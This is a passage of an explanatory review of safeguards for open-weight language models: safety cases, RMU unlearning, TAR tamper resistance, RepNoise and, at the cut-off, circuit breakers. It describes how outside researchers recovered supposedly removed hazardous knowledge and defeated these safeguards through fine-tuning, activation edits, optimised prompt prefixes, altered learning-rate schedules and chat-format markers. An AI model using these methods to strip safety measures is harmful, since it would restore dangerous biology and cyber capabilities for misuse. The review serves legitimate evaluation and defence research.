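Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often delay publishing it so that the developer can fix it first. Delay achieves less with released weights, which the developer can't recall. Delay is still worthwhile if another developer is about to release a model that relies on the same safeguard.

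### From a tested claim to a safety case

A safety case is meant to connect a claim about WMDP scores to the conclusion that a release is safe, which even a well-tested claim doesn't establish by itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control safety case, the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that other measures prevent misuse.

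Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. It rests on three others:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- Risk along that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies.
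- The safeguards will stay in place.

Test results support the second of these claims. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, records how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests answered. Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and that evading the safeguards for those requests adds *E*(*r*) days. Clymer and colleagues then assume that

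P(success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, protected) = P(success after *r*/*Q* days, unprotected)

Suppose a novice would have a 10% chance of success after 60 days with the unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 150 days, and many will have given up by then. To estimate the added risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long novices are likely to persist, multiplies it by the expected number of attempts and the damage from a success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

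Clymer and colleagues restrict their example to hosted models, and several steps of the argument fail once the weights are public. They support the third claim by arguing that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards, which isn't credible for a file that anyone can modify. A tested claim about tampering has to take its place. *E*(*r*) also changes, because the effort of evading safeguards on a hosted service can keep growing as the user makes more requests, but someone who strips the safeguard from a downloaded model does the work only once and can share the result. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a promise to fix problems within one month was enough, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make that promise.

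A filtered model is better suited to an inability case, and the rewritten claim above could be part of the evidence. The developer would also have to argue that a model scoring below 38.5% gives no serious help with the real task, that attackers can't make up for the missing knowledge by supplying documents, and that likely attackers have no more than the stated budget. The last argument looks weak if the attacker is the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, who has up to $30,000. That would pay for about 150 runs at $200 each, instead of 20, although collecting suitable training text could use up much of the money. The developer would have to repeat the tests with the larger budget or limit the safety case to attackers who have no more than the stated one.

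## Unlearning claims and the RMU checkpoints

Unlearning costs far less than training a model from scratch on filtered text, because developers can apply it to a finished model. In 2024 the leading method for removing hazardous knowledge was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Li and colleagues published it that spring alongside the WMDP benchmark and released three models treated with it. By October, two outside groups had used one of these models to show that most of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove was still in its weights.

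### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU retrains part of the model so that dangerous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

The training uses a forget set, which holds material to unlearn, and a retain set, which holds material to preserve. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub and kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. They left out the WMDP questions because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject after seeing only samples of it. For the retain set, they used Wikipedia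 articles. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the two sets were very different, since similar text in the retain set could teach the model what it was supposed to unlearn.

Before training, the software picks a random list of numbers, *u*, with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed. Multiplying *u* by a constant *c* gives the target for dangerous text. At each step, the software computes two losses at the chosen layer:

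forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖new activations − *c* × *u*‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The original activations come from an unmodified copy of the model, and *α* sets how strongly training keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the originals.

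Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, *u* were (0.6, 0.8) and *c* were 10. The target would be (6, 8). If a token from a virology paper produced (1, −1), its forget loss would be (1 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 106, and training would push its activations towards (6, 8). A token from a Wikipedia article would start with a retain loss of zero, which would rise if its activations changed. Every dangerous token has the same target, so if the training worked perfectly, later layers would receive identical activations for all of them.

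RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves memory on large models. Every other layer keeps its original weights, along with any knowledge stored in them. This is a reason to suspect that RMU blocks access to knowledge without erasing it.

### What Li and colleagues claimed and released

RMU lowered the WMDP scores of all three models to near chance, with little loss on MMLU or on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the model's conversation.

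| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

This was a large improvement on older methods. Li and colleagues tried three of them on Zephyr-7B. None brought the biology score below 43.8%, and all three lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points.

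The averages hide some damage to related subjects. CUT, the first version of the method, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, although its college biology score barely changed. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set in a harmless question can make a model trained with similar methods misbehave.

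Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models. They assumed an attacker who can see the model's answers and the probabilities behind them, but not its activations or weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model can run RMU after the customer's training and before anyone uses the result, so their threat model excluded fine-tuning after unlearning. They wrote that malicious actors could trivially restore the removed knowledge in a model with public weights, and they showed that a Mistral-7B model treated with RMU regained its cybersecurity score after they fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text.

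Other passages in the paper made stronger claims. They stated that unlearned models, even if jailbroken, lack the knowledge malicious users need, and the paper's first version added that neither probing nor adversarial attacks could recover that knowledge. The probes, classifiers trained on the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. The adversarial attack was GCG, an automated search for text that jailbreaks a model. In a test on only two prompts, GCG jailbroke the untreated Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100.

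The release gave outsiders most of what they needed to check these claims. The *WMDP Benchmark* collection from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) contains all three treated models, the questions and the training texts. The untreated models were already public, so outsiders could compare each treated model with its original. The model card for CAIS's *Zephyr RMU* gives the scores before and after treatment and a permissive MIT licence. SecureBio offered the biology papers in the forget set through a request form, on condition that recipients didn't share them, although the project later listed them on Hugging Face. The most sensitive biology questions stayed private.

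According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped identify biology questions in the benchmark that had too little potential for misuse. In April 2024 the developers removed these questions and some overlong cybersecurity ones, and replaced CUT with the simpler RMU. Scores from before and after that revision aren't strictly comparable.

### Recovery with almost no new information

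Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the released Zephyr-7B checkpoint with full access to its weights and activations. They considered unlearning a failure if an attack recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on text almost unrelated to the questions. Before attacking, they measured 29.9% on WMDP biology and 57.1% on MMLU, close to the original results.

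For comparison, they treated Zephyr-7B in two other ways themselves. One was NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method. The other was DPO, a common way to train refusals, which they applied only to the WMDP subjects. The untreated model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, and the attacks brought the treated models back to these scores:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
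| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Editing activations, weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting 0.9–2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Training on ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. A model can't learn the answers to 1,273 specialist questions from ten passages on other subjects, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. The activation edit is even clearer evidence, because it restored the whole score without any training.

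*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why such small changes work. When an RMU model detects a dangerous subject, it adds large amounts of junk to its activations, which stops the later layers from working properly. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The post concludes that RMU also has a deeper effect that removing the junk didn't reverse. Łucki and colleagues fully recovered the knowledge with a more elaborate edit, which suggests that this deeper effect also left most of it in place.

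The table also compares unlearning with ordinary refusal training. RMU is supposed to offer more, yet every attack except reading from intermediate layers recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the model trained to refuse. That exception closely resembles the probing test that Li and colleagues relied on in the original paper. RMU was particularly well suited to pass that test because it fills the activations with junk, so probes that read answers from them can fail even when the weights still contain the knowledge.

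NPO resisted the stronger attacks better than RMU did, but it also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. Because Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO model themselves, NPO's supporters could object that different settings would have worked better. That objection doesn't apply to RMU, because the attacked checkpoint came from the method's developers.

### Telling recovery apart from new learning

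When a model answers questions about viruses after someone has trained it on virology papers, the training may have uncovered knowledge that unlearning had hidden, or the model may have learned the answers from the papers. If the knowledge was only hidden, an attacker can recover facts they don't have by training the model on text that doesn't contain them, but if it was gone, they first have to find documents that do, which may be difficult for the most dangerous subjects.

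How quickly a model relearns doesn't settle whether unlearning removed the knowledge, because it's hard to say how fast is too fast without knowing how long a model that never learned the material would take. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to avoid this problem. They started from a strict definition of removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those the same process would have produced in a world where the other answer was true. In symbols,

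I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the original weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it with an attack. They took a set of facts that the model was supposed to have forgotten and split it at random into a training part, *T*, and a test part, *V*. The attacker fine-tunes the model on *T* and then asks it about *V*. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, training a model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 can't teach it that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model then starts to date Pac-Man correctly, the date must already have been in its weights, and the fine-tuning only made the model output it again.

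They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, with RMU and two other unlearning methods. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP. They cut the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 to remove overlaps, then trained on 628 and tested on 157. To make sure they were testing facts and not wording, they carried out the unlearning on plain sentences and the attack on multiple-choice questions. They measured the result as

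recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same attack

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate includes correct guesses, and guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 75%, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 33%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 82% of the above-chance score had returned. Making RMU stronger did little to prevent recovery. Even at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, the attack recovered most of the forgotten dates.

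Deeb and Roger then repeated the test on the released Zephyr-7B checkpoint and again recovered most of the lost accuracy. This showed that their earlier result was not just due to applying RMU badly to Llama 3.

They also checked whether the attack could teach facts by accident and whether it could find knowledge that was definitely there. For the first check, they invented names and birth years and ran the attack on a model that had never seen them. The best score they could get on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, only a little above chance. For the second, they taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. This training lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

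When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, although RMU's remained high. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to erase, so tests that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them can make a method look better than it is. The attack had recovered these birthdays when the researchers used their original list, which contained some duplicate names. They found and corrected the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

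A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts wouldn't help uncover the rest. Their test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### How far the tests refute the claim

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question the evidence that unlearning is shallow. They argue that some tests add so much new information to the model that they reteach it the subject, and that many results depend on spurious correlations. Published results may therefore understate the success of unlearning in some cases and overstate it in others. They recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible and account for the task they use to measure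 success.

The objection about reteaching is a good one against any test that trains on large amounts of forget-set text, including the fine-tuning experiment that Li and colleagues ran on their own method. It is weak against tests that train on ten harmless examples or edit the activations without training. Deeb and Roger train on hundreds of examples, but they designed their independent facts to address this problem.

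Spurious correlations are harder to rule out. Training on several hundred multiple-choice questions could teach a model to pick the longest option, which would help it on the held-out questions even though the facts in the training questions wouldn't. Some of the recovery on WMDP may therefore come from better test-taking. But this can't explain the recovery of historical dates, where all four options are years of equal length. Accuracy also barely rose on the control with invented birthdays, which used the same format.

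A better control for WMDP would be a model that had never seen the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that comparison with a model retrained without the forget set is the gold standard for unlearning, but considers such retraining infeasible for modern language models. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models come close to this standard at a modest size. Someone could apply RMU to the unfiltered model, run the same attack on the resulting model and a filtered one, and get a much better estimate of how much knowledge RMU had failed to remove.

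These tests refute the claim that a jailbroken RMU model lacks the knowledge, since the optimised prefix raised the biology score to 53.9% without changing the weights. They also confirm that an RMU model scores near chance in ordinary use, and they don't contradict the warning that fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find the prefix, so finding one would be harder for a user of a closed model. RMU may therefore be an extra obstacle in a hosted service, but it is a poor basis for saying that an open-weight model is safe.

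### Newer methods

Researchers still often compare unlearning methods with RMU. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses it as a main baseline, together with AdapRMU, a 2024 variant that adjusts the strength of the push to the size of the model's activations on the forget text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in them, and proposes a more selective version called SRMU. SRMU could do less damage to the model's knowledge of subjects such as virology, but that wouldn't show that it removes the dangerous knowledge. Its main test is WMDP, which an RMU model also passes while keeping most of that knowledge.

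Some developers of other methods have released their weights. OPTML-Group's *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b* is Llama 3 8B treated with SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. The checkpoint *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-uranium*, by shirasko, belongs to a collection of 67 models treated with RMU, PISCES, CRISP or SNMF. All 67 use Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B as their base model, so an outside group could compare the four methods without training anything first.

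RMU's record is a reason to be sceptical of newer methods until someone runs such tests on them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists guarantees of forgetting as an unsolved problem. Deeb and Roger ask developers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach, to test it on knowledge from pretraining, and to release both the treated models and the code. A low recovery rate when outsiders test the developers' own checkpoint would be much better evidence for a new method than another WMDP score near 25%.

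## Fine-tuning resistance claims and the dispute over TAR

RMU's developers warned that fine-tuning would undo it. In August 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues released a model treated with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method they designed to withstand fine-tuning. Early versions of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. In December 2024 Qi and colleagues reported that they had removed it in 1,000 steps, in some cases just by running the TAR developers' own attacks several times. The version published at ICLR in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

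### How TAR works

TAR first hides the dangerous knowledge, much as RMU does, and then trains the model against simulated attackers. The developers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and made separate versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The initial safeguard is called Random Mapping. Instead of RMU's single random target at one layer, it gives each token in the vocabulary its own random target and applies it at every layer:

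loss = average over forget-set tokens of (1 − |cos(activations, the token's target)|) + prediction loss on retain-set text

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Random Mapping alone lowers the model's WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to 61.6% on average.

The adversarial training that follows has an inner loop, which plays the attacker, inside an outer loop, which plays the defender. Each round goes as follows:

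1. The software fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, mostly on forget-set text, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, it measures a tamper-resistance loss on forget-set text that the simulated attacker has not used.
3. It averages the gradients of those losses and adds a gradient that protects the model's ordinary abilities.
4. It goes back to the weights from before the simulated attack, updates them with the combined gradient, and starts the next round.

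After 750 rounds, the developers have the model they release. In symbols, TAR searches for weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × L_retain(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the set of weights the simulated attacker ends up with, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. The retain loss has two parts:

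L_retain(*θ*) = prediction loss on retain-set text + ‖new activations − activations before adversarial training‖²

Working out exactly how the attacked weights depend on the starting weights would take too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed change to the weights. This lets it apply the gradient measured at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, its dangerous ability is strongest at *w* = 3, and the attacker's loss is ½(*w* − 3)². Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, two attack steps take the weight to 0.3 and then 0.57. To raise the attacker's loss, a defender measures a slope of magnitude 2.43 at that point and moves the starting weight away from 3, from 0 to −0.243. The same two-step attack now reaches only 0.37. But a long enough attack still gets close to 3, however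 far back the defender moves the starting weight.

TAR is meant to keep the attacker's loss high and flat for the whole attack. When its developers tried maximising that loss directly, the model learned to make it explode during the first few steps, but it stayed low later. For the knowledge models they instead maximise entropy, which is highest when the attacked model assigns every possible next token the same probability. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. In one 1,000-step attack that the developers plotted, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model treated with LLMU, an older unlearning method, recovered in under 20 steps of the same attack.

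The choice of simulated attackers matters a great deal. The biology model had six, which differed in their training text and used one of two learning rates. All six changed every weight in the model instead of using LoRA, and all used the full learning rate from the first step.

### The developers' own attacks

The early version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports 28 attacks on the biology model, 26 of them lasting 1,000 steps and two lasting 5,000. The conference version reports 26 attacks of 500 steps each and averages every result over three random seeds. Both versions report 24 attacks on each of the other two models. The MMLU scores in the table exclude subjects related to the one being suppressed.

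| Model and version of the paper | WMDP, untreated | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | MMLU, untreated → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, early | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 67.3% → 54.9% |
| Biology, conference | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry, early | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 68.2% → 57.9% |
| Chemistry, conference | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
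| Cybersecurity, early | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 68.2% → 55.8% |
| Cybersecurity, conference | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average this was far better than RMU, whose biology score rose to 57.7% under the early set of attacks and 64.9% under the later one. But results varied widely between attacks. In the conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 18 of the 26 attacks left the biology score at 30% or lower, and six raised it above 50%. Of those six, two used LoRA (68% and 62%), two used a very low learning rate (60% and 61%), and two used a learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets (53% and 52%). The most successful attack restored nearly all of the untreated model's score within 500 steps.

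The developers had already stated in the early version that TAR was not robust to LoRA, and suggested that later work could easily fix the problem. They had fixed a similar problem before, when an attack that mixed harmless and dangerous text broke an earlier model and raised its score to 63.9%. Adding a short version of that attack to the training brought the score down to 24.7%. This shows that TAR can make a model resist a known attack, but suggests that the resistance depends heavily on which attacks the developers think to include.

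Qi and colleagues object to averaging across attacks because it gives very little weight to the most effective one, which a real attacker would choose. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same biology text with different settings, and only two used LoRA.

The conference version adds that when an attack failed to restore the dangerous knowledge, the model's general accuracy was also low afterwards. Those attacks wrecked the model, which is a legitimate success for the defender. But the developers acknowledge that honest users could also ruin the model by fine-tuning it on data that happened to include suppressed material. This problem did not arise with data free of that material. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

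The developers also used TAR to protect refusals from fine-tuning, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. Before fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against ordinary Llama 3 (14.7%). In the same test, the success rate against a model with circuit breaking, a defence designed to resist jailbreaks, rose from 1.4% to 84.8% after fine-tuning.

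### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, because both came with clear threat models and explicit failure conditions. They kept to those threat models and checked their implementations with both groups of developers. For TAR, they used the released biology model, mainly the corrected replacement from October 2024. They had no chemistry or cybersecurity checkpoint, so they could not check the developers' scores for those models.

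They first repeated three of the developers' attacks with the developers' own code. The only change was to run each attack five times, with the training text in a new random order each time. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely, with scores near 25%, and that the third reached about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the five runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

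Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who tries it *n* times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)^*n*

which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. Repetition is cheap here. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of these 1,000-step attacks takes about 9 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 37 minutes on an Nvidia H100, so ten runs would take roughly six hours. A claim that doesn't limit the number of attempts has to hold for the attacker's best run.

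RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and others published in 2024, failed in a similar way. It is meant to keep a chat model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, by pushing its activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise:

loss = loss on harmless text − *α* × loss on harmful answers + *β* × distance between the activations and random noise

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developers had reported that a treated Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. They tested three learning rates and acknowledged that high rates could break the defence.

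The original TAR code did not shuffle the examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. With separate sets of questions, they again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models, so the overlap doesn't explain the failure.

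### Changing the training code and settings

Qi and colleagues then replaced both groups' training code with a widely used Hugging Face library and kept the main attack settings the same. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The original code had counted errors on the padding added to short examples, which wasted part of each update. Attacks on TAR also became generally more stable and successful. A real attacker is likely to use the standard library, so testing only with custom code can make a defence look stronger than it is.

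Changing how the learning rate varied over the attack had a larger effect. One of the developers' attacks gave widely varying results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues raised its learning rate more gradually at the start and let it decline later. The training text, number of steps and amount of computation stayed essentially the same, but the attack now largely restored the WMDP score every time.

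Qi and colleagues chose this change after looking at why the original attacks failed. When someone fine-tunes the TAR model in the ordinary way, the first gradients are enormous, so the first updates are too, and they probably damage the model so badly that it can't recover. Smaller early updates avoid this damage, and the loss then falls smoothly towards zero. They suspect that much of TAR's resistance comes from this instability. This fits the TAR developers' own results, in which failed attacks also ruined the model's general abilities, while attacks with very low learning rates largely succeeded.

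If this explanation is right, TAR mostly leaves the knowledge in place and makes careless training destructive. In another test that supports this, they fine-tuned the TAR model for 1,000 steps on only the developers' retain set for biology, which is text the model was never supposed to forget. This also restored most of its WMDP biology score. The retain set does contain biology, so some of the gain could be new learning. But the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did not catch up even after much longer training on their missing subject, so it's much more likely that the TAR model already had the knowledge.

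The result was even clearer for RepNoise, where fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made the model largely willing to answer harmful questions again. This attack used no more compute than the developers' own larger attacks.

### Changing the format of the questions

The original TAR model had a weakness that took no fine-tuning to exploit. The usual WMDP test gives the model a question as plain text and compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Ordinary chat software adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. When Qi and colleagues added these markers, the model often replied in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers pick out its answers. With either method, the model scored above 45% on the biology questions.

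Even a single marker at the start of the text made a difference. The table gives the WMDP biology scores when the software compares the four letters, with no fine-tuning.

| Format of the question | Untreated Llama 3 | Original TAR model | Replacement TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Chat markers | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
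| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The original model's score of 24.0% therefore reflected the question format as well as the training. The replacement model stayed close to 25% in every format, and also when readers extracted its answers from full replies. The developers attribute the original model's weakness to biology text that had contaminated its training data.

### The cost to ordinary abilities

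The replacement also had a serious problem. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced unrelated fragments of words and code. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless biology questions and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so fluent text scores low. Average perplexity was 3.8 for untreated Llama 3, 5.0 for the original TAR model and 16.4 for the replacement.

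The damage extended well beyond biology:

| Test | Untreated Llama 3 | Original TAR model | Replacement TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
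| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The developers had measured the loss of general knowledge with MMLU, where scores fell by about ten points. But MMLU only requires a model to rank four letters, so it can miss when a model can no longer write several coherent sentences in a row. School mathematics requires that ability, and the models scored almost zero on it. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps because the training had weakened its original refusals.

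These figures favor TAR because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the start marker and reported the better result. No single format produced the best score on both BBH and conversation. The replacement scored 24.9% on BBH without the marker and 0.2% with it, but its conversation score was 5.3 out of 10 with the marker and 2.3 without.

### The developers' reply and the narrower claim

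The developers replied in an appendix to the conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the attacker's training text, and traced their earlier results to the data-loading software, which had ignored the random seeds they set and used a default one. Their test attacks had therefore presented text in orders already used in the model's adversarial training. The early scores measured resistance to those orders, which a real attacker would have no reason to follow.

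After correcting this, the developers ran a 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs. The developers argue that TAR consistently resists nearly all of their attacks for up to 500 steps. They consider this a large improvement because the attacks simulated during TAR's training last only 64 steps.

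In the conference version's abstract, "thousands" of steps became "hundreds", and the claim that tamper resistance is a tractable problem became a claim that progress on it is possible. The assumed attacker fine-tunes for about 500 steps rather than 1,000 to 5,000, and the two 5,000-step attacks no longer appear. In the early results, leaving out Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, raised the average biology score after attack from 31.3% to 46.9%. In the later results, leaving it out makes almost no difference after attack, with 35.5% against 35.2%. Random Mapping still matters before an attack, because without it the model scores 47.3%.

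### What the tests refuted

The tests refute the claim that the released biology model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Several attacks restored most of its score within 1,000 steps, including some that the developers had reported as unsuccessful. The tests also show that the original TAR model still had much of the biology knowledge it was supposed to have lost, since changing the question format brought it out. RepNoise's claim fails within its own limits, at learning rates its developers had chosen.

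The claim about hundreds of steps is harder to judge because it can be read in two ways. The abstract states that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards", which is literally false, because the developers' own LoRA attacks nearly did so in 500 steps. The claim still holds if it is taken to mean most attacks that change every weight. Qi and colleagues reported their results after 1,000 steps, so they did not directly test the claim. They accept that defences like TAR may make some attacks harder.

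The claim that TAR preserves the model's ordinary abilities became narrower. TAR preserves most of the model's MMLU score, as the developers reported, but that score doesn't support the broader claim that the model remains useful.

Some of these findings did not require the weights. Anyone able to send text to the models could have found the garbled biology answers, the loss of mathematical ability, and the original model's higher scores with chat markers, which a hosted service would normally add automatically. Other problems were visible in the published code, such as that RepNoise counted padding and that the training text came in a fixed order. The fine-tuning results and the measurements of exploding gradients that led to the gentler attack did require the weights.

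Releasing only the code would have been a poor substitute for releasing the weights. Training TAR takes 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 rounds of 64), compared with 1,000 steps for one of the attacks, so outsiders who trained their own version would have needed far more compute. The developers could also have said that any weakness came from a mistake in the copy. Because Qi and colleagues attacked the developers' own checkpoint, the developers could reproduce the variation, find its cause and correct their scores. The replacement model is still the natural target for testing the narrower claim. The obvious next test is to run the gentler attack for 500 steps with several random seeds.

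## Jailbreak resistance claims and the circuit-breaker models

The developers of RMU and TAR tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place and is meant to stop the model from using it in a harmful answer, whatever prompt the attacker writes. In June 2024, researchers from the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety described the technique in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and released two treated models. They reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% against the stronger one. By the end of August, one outside group had reached 100% on that model by feeding it numbers instead of text, and another had reached 52% with human testers who only chatted with it.

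### How representation rerouting works

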